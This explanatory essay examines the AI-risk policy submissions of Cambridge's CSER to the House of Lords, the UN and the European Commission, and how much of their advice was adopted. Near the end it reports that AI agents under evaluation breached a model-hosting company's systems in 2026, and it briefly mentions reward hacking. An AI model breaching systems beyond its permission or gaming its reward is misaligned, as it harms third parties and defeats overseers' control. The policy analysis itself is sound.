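# CSER's policy submissions on AI and extreme risk

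## CSER and its 2017 evidence to the House of Lords

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. CSER's researchers study possible sources of such risks, including AI and engineered pathogens, and ways to reduce the risks. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the centre in 2012 because they thought universities gave far too little attention to the catastrophes that new technology might cause. Since 2017 its staff have sent advice on AI to the UK Parliament and government, the European Commission and the United Nations.

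The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), also at Cambridge, opened in 2016 with a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, and Price became its first academic director. LCFI works only on AI, including its present-day uses, while CSER works on catastrophe from any source. Their researchers often write together, so it can be hard to tell which centre an idea came from.

Many of the British documents began with a call for evidence. A parliamentary committee chooses a subject, publishes a list of questions with a deadline, and invites anyone to answer in writing. It publishes the answers it accepts, each with a reference number, and questions some witnesses in person. Then it writes a report with recommendations, and the government replies. The committee doesn't have to use the evidence it receives, and the government doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

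Some of CSER's submissions represent the views of the centre as an institution, but others, including the 2017 evidence to the House of Lords, represent only the views of the researchers who signed them.

It is harder to tell whether a submission changed anything, and two labels help separate the strong cases from the weak ones. *Credited uptake* means that an official body adopts a recommendation and cites or names the submission or its authors. An *uncredited match* means that the body adopts the same measure without naming CSER, so influence is possible but unproven. Popular ideas reach a committee from many sources, and if thirty witnesses ask for the same thing, a match is almost no evidence that any one of them influenced the decision.

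### Beard's evidence and the case against it

The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee issued its call for evidence on 19 July. It received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses over 22 sessions, according to its final report, *AI in the UK* (2018).

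One of the written answers came from Simon Beard, whom the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning later introduced as CSER's academic programme manager and senior research adviser. Three CSER colleagues, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, helped with *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), as did Martina Kunz of LCFI and Andrew Ware of the University of New Hampshire. The submission has three parts, each organised around questions the AI committee had asked.

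The first part is about who benefits from AI, a slightly surprising opening for a centre whose remit includes extinction. The committee had asked who gains most and least from AI and how to reduce the disparities. Beard and colleagues replied that the distribution of AI's benefits, as well as their size, should be a primary concern in assessing the technology's potential. On this view, a large total gain is not enough to show that a development is worth having, because the same total could go to nearly everyone or to a handful of firms.

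The submission's second topic was the potential for future advances in AI to cause catastrophe. It raised this under the committee's question about ethical implications and how to resolve the negative ones. Because the claim concerned systems that did not yet exist, it did not depend on showing that any AI system in 2017 could cause a catastrophe. The committee was less willing to accept the submission's view on this point than on any other.

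In the third part, Beard and colleagues discussed the role of government, including whether it should regulate AI at all. They considered how governments might intervene to mitigate the risks, and warned that intervention could make the problem worse as well as better. That warning applies to subsidies and visas for AI developers as well as to clumsy regulation. The British government's Industrial Strategy of November 2017 aimed to put the country at the forefront of AI. A state that pays for faster development without also paying for checks on it could plausibly add to the danger that Beard and colleagues had described earlier.

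LCFI sent its own evidence, written mainly by its executive director, Stephen Cave. In its notice of Beard's submission, CSER called LCFI its "sister organisation" and said that CSER staff and collaborators had contributed to Cave's text, just as Kunz had contributed to Beard's. The two Cambridge centres had helped with each other's submissions, which is a reason not to treat their evidence as independent.

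The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that argues for wide use of data, took the opposite side. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, its analyst Nick Wallace wrote that there was little or no evidence for fears about AI that the think tank considered hyperbolic, including cataclysmic job losses, loss of privacy, bias, human extinction and enslavement. The think tank argued that AI's long-term benefits depend on plentiful data, so policymakers should avoid overzealous data protection rules that would hold back AI firms.

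The disagreement depends on what should count as evidence. Wallace was right about extinction if only observed harm counts, and by that standard he would remain right until the moment of disaster. If arguments about future systems also count, the good behaviour of 2017's image classifiers and chatbots is weak reassurance. Wallace's side has a serious point about cost, since people can use a sufficiently frightening story about the future to justify almost any restriction, and restrictions cost money immediately.

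But CSER weakened its case by listing extinction alongside privacy and bias, for which there was already evidence of harm. Lord Hollick, a member of the committee, later reminded the House of Lords (2018), for example, that the Royal Free Hospital had given the AI company DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records. The Information Commissioner ruled that the deal did not comply with the Data Protection Act.

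### How the committee treated long-term risk

The committee published its report, with 74 recommendations, on 16 April 2018. It made recommendations on several issues from Wallace's list, namely bias, privacy, job losses and the market power of large technology companies, but in effect set aside the far end of the list. Its members wrote that they had discussed machines that surpass human cognition, but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

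Much of this followed from how the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence defined its subject near the start of its report. The committee distinguished general AI, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities and potentially more, from narrow AI, which performs particular tasks. It said "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow systems unless stated otherwise, because progress had come from these systems and they would probably have the greatest effect on people's lives, whereas there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. It cited one witness, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for the judgement about general AI. The chapter on mitigating AI's risks accordingly deals with legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, and has no obvious place for the catastrophes in the second part of Beard's evidence.

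Many AI researchers also told the committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly negative view of their field. Some witnesses added that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from more immediate problems. The committee did not fully endorse these complaints, but it leaned towards the same view in its summary. When the House of Lords debated the report in November 2018, Lord Clement-Jones told peers that the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", the entrepreneur who had warned loudly that AI was a threat to humanity. He did not count the committee among the blind optimists either. The evidence had persuaded its members that AI's risks could be avoided or their impact reduced.

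That confidence has only partly held up. In the House of Lords' *AI Systems* (2026) debate in January 2026, the government's spokesperson told peers that some experts thought artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2030, and that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over even the next five years. The 2018 committee described the technology of its time accurately enough, but it may have been wrong to use that description to decide which future risks deserved a chapter.

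The report goes further in one of the five principles it proposed for a national AI code. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) set out the principles on the day the report was published. The last would forbid anyone to give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". Taken literally, this is stronger than most things a researcher on existential risk would ask for. The committee included no means of enforcement, though it suggested that the code might one day provide a basis for legislation.

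The committee was closer to Beard's evidence on the other two points. It called the risk of greater social and regional inequality from AI "very real" and told the government to set out plans to deal with it. It was also wary of hasty regulation. It considered blanket AI-specific rules inappropriate "at this stage" and preferred to rely on existing regulators. Neither position is distinctive enough to trace to Beard, since inequality was an obvious concern in 2017 and reluctance to regulate was, if anything, the position of Beard's opponents.

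The committee received the evidence. Its witness list includes both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Ware under the reference AIC0150, which is very likely the number of the joint submission. The most likely places for the committee to cite it are the passages on general AI and misuse, but the footnotes there cite other sources. They cite Wooldridge on the prospects for general AI, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the security company NCC Group and several individual witnesses on misuse.

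### Misuse, and the research that should stay unpublished

The committee's report does name CSER, but in connection with a different document. In February 2018, as the committee was finishing its work, CSER co-published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for a New American Security, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and OpenAI. Its 26 authors included Beard, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Belfield. The paper examined how criminals, hostile states and others might use AI against computer systems, in physical attacks and in politics, and argued that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and new ones possible. It urged researchers to take seriously that their work could help attackers, and asked whether some sensitive work should go through a risk assessment before publication.

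The Lords committee opened its report with an imagined day in a life full of AI. In one scene, a person nearly believes an email, apparently from a partner, asking for bank login details. A footnote cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* for the point that spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to one victim, takes a lot of human labour, and that automation could remove this limit. The footnote clearly credits CSER, but it supports a fact about cyberattacks rather than a recommendation, so it falls short of credited uptake.

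The fuller discussion of misuse drew on the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's visit to Cambridge on 16 November 2017, when it met academics at LCFI, Microsoft researchers and two AI start-ups. The LCFI researchers told the committee that many advances in AI have several applications, some useful and some open to abuse, and that AI researchers can be naïve about what others might do with their results. They proposed that around 1% of AI research, concerning applications with a high risk of misuse, should go unpublished, arguing that its risks outweigh its benefits.

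The committee's wording does not make clear whether the 1% is a share of all AI research or only of research on risky applications, and the second would be far smaller. Either way, the proposal went against common practice in the field. The committee noted that many AI researchers prefer openness and that even large corporations release some of their work openly.

The committee put the idea to two witnesses. Mark Briers, who ran the defence and security programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, accepted that researchers have an ethical responsibility to ensure their output does not lend itself to obvious misuse, and to mitigate the risks where appropriate. But he preferred "principles and guidelines, as opposed to definitive rules", citing 3D printing, which lets people make illegal guns but has also produced major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial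 College London agreed and pointed to cybersecurity, where companies pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws privately, so the company can fix them before attackers find out.

Hankin's precedent answers the LCFI proposal better than Briers's, though it supports the proposal more than it might seem to. A bug bounty works by keeping a dangerous finding quiet for a while. It also assumes that somebody can issue a fix, which is often true for a flaw in a program but much less often for a general technique, such as one for imitating a person's writing style. Where no fix exists, delay achieves little and the choice is again whether to publish.

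The committee wrote that the potential for others to turn well-meaning AI research to harm was "significant", and that the Alan Turing Institute and the government's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation were well placed to advise researchers. It did not recommend secrecy, but it thought measures beyond guidelines were necessary. It recommended that universities and research councils insist, before providing any funding for AI research, that applicants show awareness of how others might misuse the research and set out the steps they will take to prevent it.

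A condition on funding has advantages over a limit on publication because it applies before anyone has produced a dangerous result and doesn't require anyone to censor finished work. But it relies on applicants to foresee the misuse themselves, which the LCFI researchers had said they were bad at. It also doesn't affect companies that fund their own research, and the committee had observed that leadership in AI had passed from governments and universities to the private sector.

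The evidence had mixed influence on the committee. The committee named LCFI's researchers as the source of the worry and of the 1% figure, but declined their remedy. The measure it adopted looks more like Briers's remark about mitigation turned into a requirement. Its call for researchers to be "alive to" the implications of their work resembles what CSER and its co-publishers had urged two months earlier, but the committee did not cite them at that point, so this is at most an uncredited match.

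### The government's reply

Ministers replied at the end of June 2018. In their covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital industries, called the report timely and well informed. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), which gave the detailed answers, was less favourable on misuse.

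UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees the research councils, agreed with the recommendation on funding. It said that peer reviewers already assessed ethical issues, that it used a more specific framework for responsible research where appropriate, and that these existing processes would take account of concerns about AI. The committee had asked for a new condition that every applicant would have to meet before receiving money. UKRI accepted the principle but did not offer such a condition, so the reply alone gives little reason to think that anything would change for applicants.

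The government put off the companion recommendation, on advice to researchers about misuse. It grouped this with eight others concerning the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and acknowledged that it had answered them only in part or left them out. It said it was still setting up the centre and would soon consult on its role. The government agreed with the committee that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate. It promised a ministerial working group to look for areas where rules needed to adapt, and a £10 million fund to help regulators develop new approaches.

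Lord Clement-Jones described the result to the House of Lords that November as a "mixed scorecard". In his opening speech, he praised progress on data portability and complained about the Ministry of Defence's unusual definition of autonomous weapons, but did not include the funding condition among either the successes or the failures. The committee had also recommended the approach of Baroness Warnock, whose inquiry in the 1980s led to Britain's rules on embryo research. In *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI, Lord Clement-Jones said of this approach that "sadly it has not been followed".

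## The 2019 proposal to the United Nations for an international AI regime

The House of Lords committee could advise only the British government, although many of AI's problems cross borders. In July 2018, three months after the committee reported, the UN Secretary-General appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to suggest how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of the Chinese technology company Alibaba chaired it. The 20 members had nine months to report, and AI was one of many subjects, alongside internet access, mobile money and cybersecurity. Their terms of reference required them to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures, which made proposals for new ones less likely to succeed. The panel received 167 written submissions, according to its final report,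 *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019).

In joint advice titled *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, seven researchers from Cambridge and Oxford argued that digital cooperation would "rise or fall" with the use or misuse of AI, and proposed a permanent international regime for AI under the UN. In international relations, a regime is the set of rules, norms and decision-making procedures that states and others expect to apply in some field. Luke Kemp, Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zoe Cremer worked at CSER. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Jade Leung worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

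### Governing near-term and long-term problems together

Kemp and colleagues divided AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones. The near-term problems involved capabilities that already existed or would arrive within five years, and included human oversight of military AI, biased algorithms, cybercrime, cyberwarfare, surveillance, self-driving vehicles and automated propaganda. The long-term problems were that widespread job losses could widen inequality and destabilise countries, and that military advances could leave states unsure of their relative strength, leading one to miscalculate and start a war.

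The last long-term item was high-level machine intelligence, which Kemp and colleagues defined as an AI system that, without help, does as well as the average person on most cognitive tests and most economically important tasks. A year later, three of them used a stricter definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet the first definition long before the second, so the same term can refer to dangers that begin at very different times.

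The proposal warned that such a system could cause catastrophic damage through accident or strategic misuse if it were not "value-aligned with wider society". An AI system that faithfully obeyed a dictator would fail this test because it would be aligned only with its owner.

The proposal gave two reasons for governing near-term problems and long-term effects "in tandem". First, how governments handle the near-term problems will shape later policy and technology, which should persuade people who care mainly about distant catastrophe to take an interest in today's rules. Second, the long-term effects could dwarf everything else, which should persuade people occupied with today's harms to look further ahead.

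The submission gives no example of the link, but one would be a country that learns to audit the software advising its generals today and so has inspectors and legal precedents when much stronger systems arrive. Early choices can also do harm, since rules written for self-driving cars may fit a general-purpose system badly and be hard to undo. The argument supports considering the two lists together, but it doesn't show that one institution should handle both.

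### Three institutions and a voting scheme

Kemp and colleagues were more definite about the regime's possible parts than about its legal form, which they left open. The regime could be a UN specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the World Trade Organization, or a subsidiary body like the UN Environment Programme.

The proposal included a coordinator of international AI law. The International Maritime Organization, the parties to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the Council of Europe were already making rules that touched on AI, but they had different memberships and purposes. The coordinator would bring these efforts together and prompt new treaties on neglected issues. Its model was the UN Environment Programme, which had helped bring about the 1985 Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer.

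They also wanted an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, because they saw a "dire need" to measure and forecast the technology's progress and effects. It would report every three years and produce quick assessments of special issues in between. Canada and France had already announced an International Panel on AI in December 2018. Kemp and colleagues welcomed that panel and hoped that, if it succeeded, it would become truly intergovernmental and cover subjects it had left out, such as weapons.

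The most ambitious part of the proposal was a UN AI Research Organisation, which would use pooled government money to build AI in the public interest, for instance to help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, health and the environment. Its secondary goal would be basic research on improving AI techniques under the safest possible conditions. The organisation was meant to draw talented researchers into cooperation, but the proposal named no model for it and suggested no budget. Whether it would make the world safer depends on where those researchers came from. Hiring them away from competing companies might slow the race between those companies, but funding additional researchers would speed up AI development.

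The proposal modelled its decision-making on the International Labour Organization (ILO), where employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside governments. In the AI version, states would share voting rights with representatives of other "critical stakeholder" groups. The proposal deferred the hard questions of which groups would vote and how many votes each would have. AI companies would be obvious candidates, and they would then be voting on their own regulation.

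### The costs of a single centre

Three of the seven authors, Cihon, Maas and Kemp, soon examined the idea more sceptically in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). The paper cited the 2019 proposal as a call for centralised agencies and used the history of international institutions to assess that idea. It defined centralisation as putting the governance of an issue under a single umbrella body. Centralisation is a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

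Some historical evidence supports having a strong central body. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A single body also saves money and travel, which matters most to poor countries and civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

Environmental treaties that overlap or compete do not have to defer to the UN Environment Programme, the model for the coordinator proposed in 2019. Cihon and colleagues linked this lack of central authority to turf wars and contradictory policies. Their main example was the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which countries replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. A coordinator of AI law with no more authority could have the same problems.

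A central institution takes longer to set up if it has more authority. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. Negotiations over new technology tend to be slow when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

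A central body can also be brittle, meaning that it fails to adapt or falls under the influence of those it should oversee. For example, the ILO, the other model for the 2019 proposal, had great difficulty reforming its participation and rulemaking in the 1990s. Wide membership also trades off against strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement, for example, so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Some of the states that lead in AI had resisted rules on landmines and cyberwarfare, and cyberwarfare was one of the gaps that the 2019 regime was supposed to fill.

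Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and recommended monitoring it to see whether the separate efforts would become coordinated on their own or prove inadequate.

This falls short of a retraction, and the 2019 proposal had anticipated part of the problem by calling for a review of the regime's principles every three years. But that review would not change the voting rules, and the ILO had struggled to change rules of that kind. The drawbacks also differ among the three institutions. A forecasting panel would require states to give up almost nothing, could start small, and would do limited damage if it failed, while all of the objections apply to a treaty coordinator with real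 authority.

### The panel's report of June 2019

The UN panel did not recommend an institution specifically for AI, but its members largely shared the researchers' diagnosis. They counted more than a thousand mechanisms for digital cooperation, which overlapped considerably and had no simple point of entry, and complained of a lack of reliable data for policy.

The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation proposed something close to the opposite. It offered three designs: a stronger version of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's existing meeting on internet policy; a set of self-governing networks that would write voluntary norms; and a "digital commons" with working groups, an annual meeting and a small UN secretariat. None would make binding rules. An annex of principles called for highly distributed decisions and a balance of power "without centralised top-down control". The panel's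 members did not agree on the designs and put them forward as a starting point for consultation.

On AI, the panel wanted people to be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems and remain accountable for them, with audits to check compliance. It also opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to machines. These recommendations overlap with the near-term list, but by 2019 there were already more than a dozen sets of AI principles, many of them similar. None of the panel's recommendations dealt with high-level machine intelligence.

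Neither CSER nor any of the seven authors appears in the report's 214 endnotes or its list of partners. The panel named other contributors, including Microsoft and the Latin American rights group Derechos Digitales, so it had no policy against doing so.

CSER's executive director at the time did not expect such submissions to have much direct influence. In comments beneath the copy of Kemp and colleagues' advice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the director called open calls for evidence "noisy processes" and a poor way to influence policy on controversial topics. The submissions' main use was to establish CSER as a reputable source, so that officials could justify consulting it in more depth. That aim is reasonable, but the director acknowledged that it was difficult to separate the effect of submissions from that of the Cambridge and Oxford names, or of meetings that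 would have happened anyway. The director also described CSER's recommendations as generally sensible and noncontroversial, but a plan for three new international institutions is more contentious than that description suggests.

### What the UN has built since

The Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 and convened it in October 2023. Its members included CSER's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, serving in a personal capacity. He could have brought CSER's ideas into the UN, but his membership does not show that the 2019 proposal reached the UN through him.

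*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, provided some of the monitoring that Cihon and colleagues had asked for. It examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 countries to none, so the separate efforts had not organised themselves well, at least on participation.

The advisory body nevertheless declined to recommend an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Its members said that nobody had yet made the case for one and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks, whereas Kemp and colleagues had wanted near-term and long-term issues handled together. They would reconsider if, for example, developers seemed likely to build uncontrollable systems, or if systems showed signs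 of superintelligence. Yet they conceded that AI develops so quickly and is so opaque that governments that wait for a visible danger may act too late. This is a good argument against their own timetable, and their only response was to propose continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue.

Of the three institutions proposed in 2019, only the forecasting panel now exists in recognisable form. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, and the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from the economy to human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

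The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is the first in an annual series, whereas Kemp and colleagues had suggested a report every three years. The speed of AI progress supports the shorter interval. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, complexity would grow about 35-fold to 500-fold over three years.

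The panel also consists of independent experts, while the 2019 proposal was for a body that would eventually become intergovernmental. Tony Oweke has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Independence protects the science but may make the findings easier for governments to ignore.

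The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has produced something much like the quick special assessments proposed in 2019. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and the immediate lesson it drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

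This incident supports governing the issues on the two lists together better than anything in the 2019 submission does. Kemp and colleagues had put misaligned systems on the long-term list and cyberattacks on the near-term one. The breach belonged on both, and ordinary security measures might have limited it.

The scientific panel recommended by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence resembles an idea in the 2019 proposal, but the body did not mention the proposal when recommending the panel. It cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN's committee on atomic radiation among its precedents. Canada and France had also announced a similar idea before the Cambridge and Oxford researchers wrote their proposal.

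The UN has adopted less of the proposed coordinator. The advisory body recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to act as "glue" between other bodies. The office would have supported meetings and advised the Secretary-General, but promoting new treaties would not have been part of its job. It would have focused on civilian uses of AI, which would have excluded many of Kemp and colleagues' concerns about weapons and cyberwarfare. The UN did create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first two meetings scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva and May 2027 in New York. The dialogue gives governments a place to compare policies, which is much less than a standing institution that brings treaties together. The advisory body also did not credit Kemp and colleagues when it made the case for the office and the dialogue.

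There is no UN AI Research Organisation. The nearest official idea is the advisory body's "distributed-CERN", named after the European physics laboratory where governments pool money and talent. It would give researchers in many countries shared access to computing and AI tools. The advisory body did not want it to concentrate hardware, talent and data in one place, whereas the 2019 plan depended on bringing talent together. The advisory body accepted that governments might one day pool resources for AI research as part of a bargain over enforceable limits, again without referring to the 2019 proposal.

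None of these bodies has a voting scheme like the ILO's. The scientific panel's members serve as experts, and the advisory body's plan for the dialogue allowed companies and civil society to contribute their views during part of each session, but not to vote.

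## The submissions to the European Commission on AI regulation, 2019 to 2021

Unlike the House of Lords committee and the UN panel, the European Commission drafts EU legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and adopt. Researchers from CSER and LCFI answered three of the Commission's consultations on AI between 2019 and 2021. Two of these led to the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, so readers can compare what the researchers asked for with what the law requires.

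The 2019 response concerned draft voluntary ethics guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside specialists that the Commission had appointed. The 2020 and 2021 responses dealt with binding rules.

*Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (June 2020) commented on the White Paper on AI, a discussion document that the Commission had issued in February. Haydn Belfield, José Hernández-Orallo, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Matthijs Maas, Alexa Hagerty and Jess Whittlestone wrote the response and introduced themselves as a group of academic researchers with posts in Valencia, Copenhagen and Cambridge. They named LCFI but not CSER, although CSER posted the response on its website as the work of "our researchers". They wrote about safety failures in power grids and advanced systems that are hard to understand and control, but did not mention human extinction, which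 Beard had raised with the Lords in 2017.

### The argument against self-assessment

The White Paper proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and in a way that carried significant risks. It would then need a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements. Either the maker or an independent body can carry out such a check. The White Paper proposed independent testing centres, and the researchers' main request was that the Commission keep this plan and "not water it down".

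Belfield and colleagues gave three reasons for not letting companies assess themselves, which they called "marking their own homework". Small firms would each have to build a system of self-assessment, which would put them at a disadvantage. Developers are often not experts in the harm their products could do, so it is better to build that expertise in dedicated centres. Self-assessment had also failed before, at Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon among others.

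These reasons are not equally strong. Independent assessment also costs money, so it helps small firms only if the centres charge less than an in-house system would cost. The researchers wanted the centres to advise small firms throughout the process, but did not discuss fees. Volkswagen is an awkward example because it programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and lower their emissions during them, which can fool an outside tester as easily as an in-house one. Boeing is a better example, since the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

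The point about expertise is the most persuasive, but it relied on centres that did not yet exist. Oxford researchers also supported independent assessment in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They quoted a judgement that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring its safety, and asked the Commission to fund research on better ones. Without good tests, even an impartial examiner might not know much more than the developer.

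The Center for Data Innovation, whose analyst Nick Wallace had argued against strict rules in 2017, opposed the plan. In *Response to the European Commission’s Consultation on the White Paper*, Chivot called the proposed checks "onerous and counterproductive". The think tank argued that the Commission was embracing the precautionary principle and imposing unrealistic requirements, and that this would slow AI development and adoption in Europe.

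The Cambridge group had already addressed the concern about cost, arguing that only high-risk uses would bear it and that engineers accept strict checks in comparable fields. Bridges must meet stringent requirements, so it makes little sense to hold self-driving cars to a lower standard. The group also expected common rules to help European companies by creating a level playing field. The Centre for the Governance of AI added that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had contributed significantly to the slowdown of the American nuclear industry. An industry can therefore lose more from one disaster than from regulation. But Belfield and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the checks, so they did not show that the benefits would exceed it.

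### Records, suppliers and systems already in use

The White Paper divided AI uses into high-risk and other uses. Belfield and colleagues suggested several tiers of risk, as Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed, so that rules could fit each use more closely. They also wanted the European Commission to consider scale, because a system that recommends posts on social media might be harmless with thousands of users and a serious risk to society with tens of millions.

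Several of their technical requests came from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by a large group of researchers that included Belfield and Shahar Avin. It proposed ways for developers to make claims about their systems that outsiders could verify. One was to keep records of compute, the computing resources that go into training or running an AI system. If a company has much more computing power than it reports using on a project, an auditor can ask what the rest is for. The response also took from the report:

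- audit trails, which log each step in designing, training and testing a system;
- red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- bounties for outsiders who discover bias or safety flaws;
- security features in the hardware.

Belfield and colleagues also wanted companies to record incidents such as bugs, unexpected behaviour and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. Companies could share these records anonymously so that firms could learn from each other's near misses. The Oxford response made the same proposal and cited *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* for it. It also noted that firms might stay silent to protect their reputations, and suggested legal requirements or payments to encourage reporting.

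The Cambridge researchers opposed any "grandfather clause" exempting systems already in use. They argued that the release date of a system doing high-risk work is irrelevant, and that an exemption would reward companies for rushing a product out just before the deadline.

On remote biometric identification, such as cameras that pick out faces in a crowd, they wrote, "We need a moratorium." They pointed to earlier pauses in research on recombinant DNA and on making viruses more dangerous. But the option they chose on the consultation form would have stopped such use in public places only until the EU had specific guidelines or legislation, however permissive.

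### The feedback on the draft Act

The Commission published its draft Act in April 2021. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues responded in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), again writing as a group of academics but this time naming both CSER and LCFI. Sam Clarke had joined the group and Hagerty had left. The group generally supported the draft and focused on whether it could adapt to new capabilities and deal with harm to society as a whole.

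Annex III of the draft listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Article 7 allowed the Commission to add a use if it belonged to one of those areas (point 1(a)) and threatened health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed (point 1(b)). Clarke and colleagues proposed deleting point 1(a) so that the Commission could also add new areas. Their example was a digital assistant that gives people financial, legal or medical advice, which did not appear to fit any of the eight.

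The areas limit what officials can regulate without new legislation, so the obvious objection to deleting point 1(a) is that it would have let them regulate any sector. The adopted Act weakens this objection somewhat, because Parliament or the Council can block any addition within three months.

The 2021 feedback also asked that the Commission be able to list systems that pose a substantial risk of societal harm. An assistant that steadily promotes certain products or ideologies could distort markets and democracy without measurably harming any one user. The Centre for the Governance of AI had made a similar request in 2020, but advised caution because the causes of such harm are difficult to establish. It noted that closer inspection had not supported claims that YouTube recommends increasingly radical videos. The 2021 feedback called for more public funding to monitor AI's effects, but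 did not specify how much harm would qualify a system for the list.

One far-sighted part of the feedback concerned general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be adapted to many tasks. Suppose one company builds a language model like OpenAI's GPT-3, and a software firm trains it further on specialised examples to help make legal or medical decisions. Clarke and colleagues warned that the draft did not make clear which company had to comply. The model's builder could say it never intended a high-risk use. The software firm did intend one, but it did not choose the original training data and may be unable to vouch for it.

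In 2020, Belfield and colleagues called it "clearly insufficient" to make the software firm solely responsible, because the general-purpose component may be the part that most needs testing. They wanted the component's supplier to meet the requirements too. The 2021 feedback left the division of duties open but urged the Commission to settle it before general-purpose models dominated the market.

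Clarke and colleagues also asked for scheduled reviews of the Act's annexes, since arms control bodies had often struggled to keep their lists up to date. They worried that industry would capture the common specifications, the detailed technical rules that a company can follow to show that it complies. For example, a company that knows its AI health adviser is less accurate for one group of people could lobby for a measure of fairness that hides the gap, or alter the test data until the gap is no longer obvious. The researchers wanted civil society groups to attend the meetings and submit proposals, which would help only if those groups could afford people who understand the statistics.

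### What the adopted Act contains

The table compares ten of the requests with the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| Request | Year | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment before deployment | 2020 | 43 | Partly adopted: required for some products and biometric systems, but developers check most listed uses themselves |
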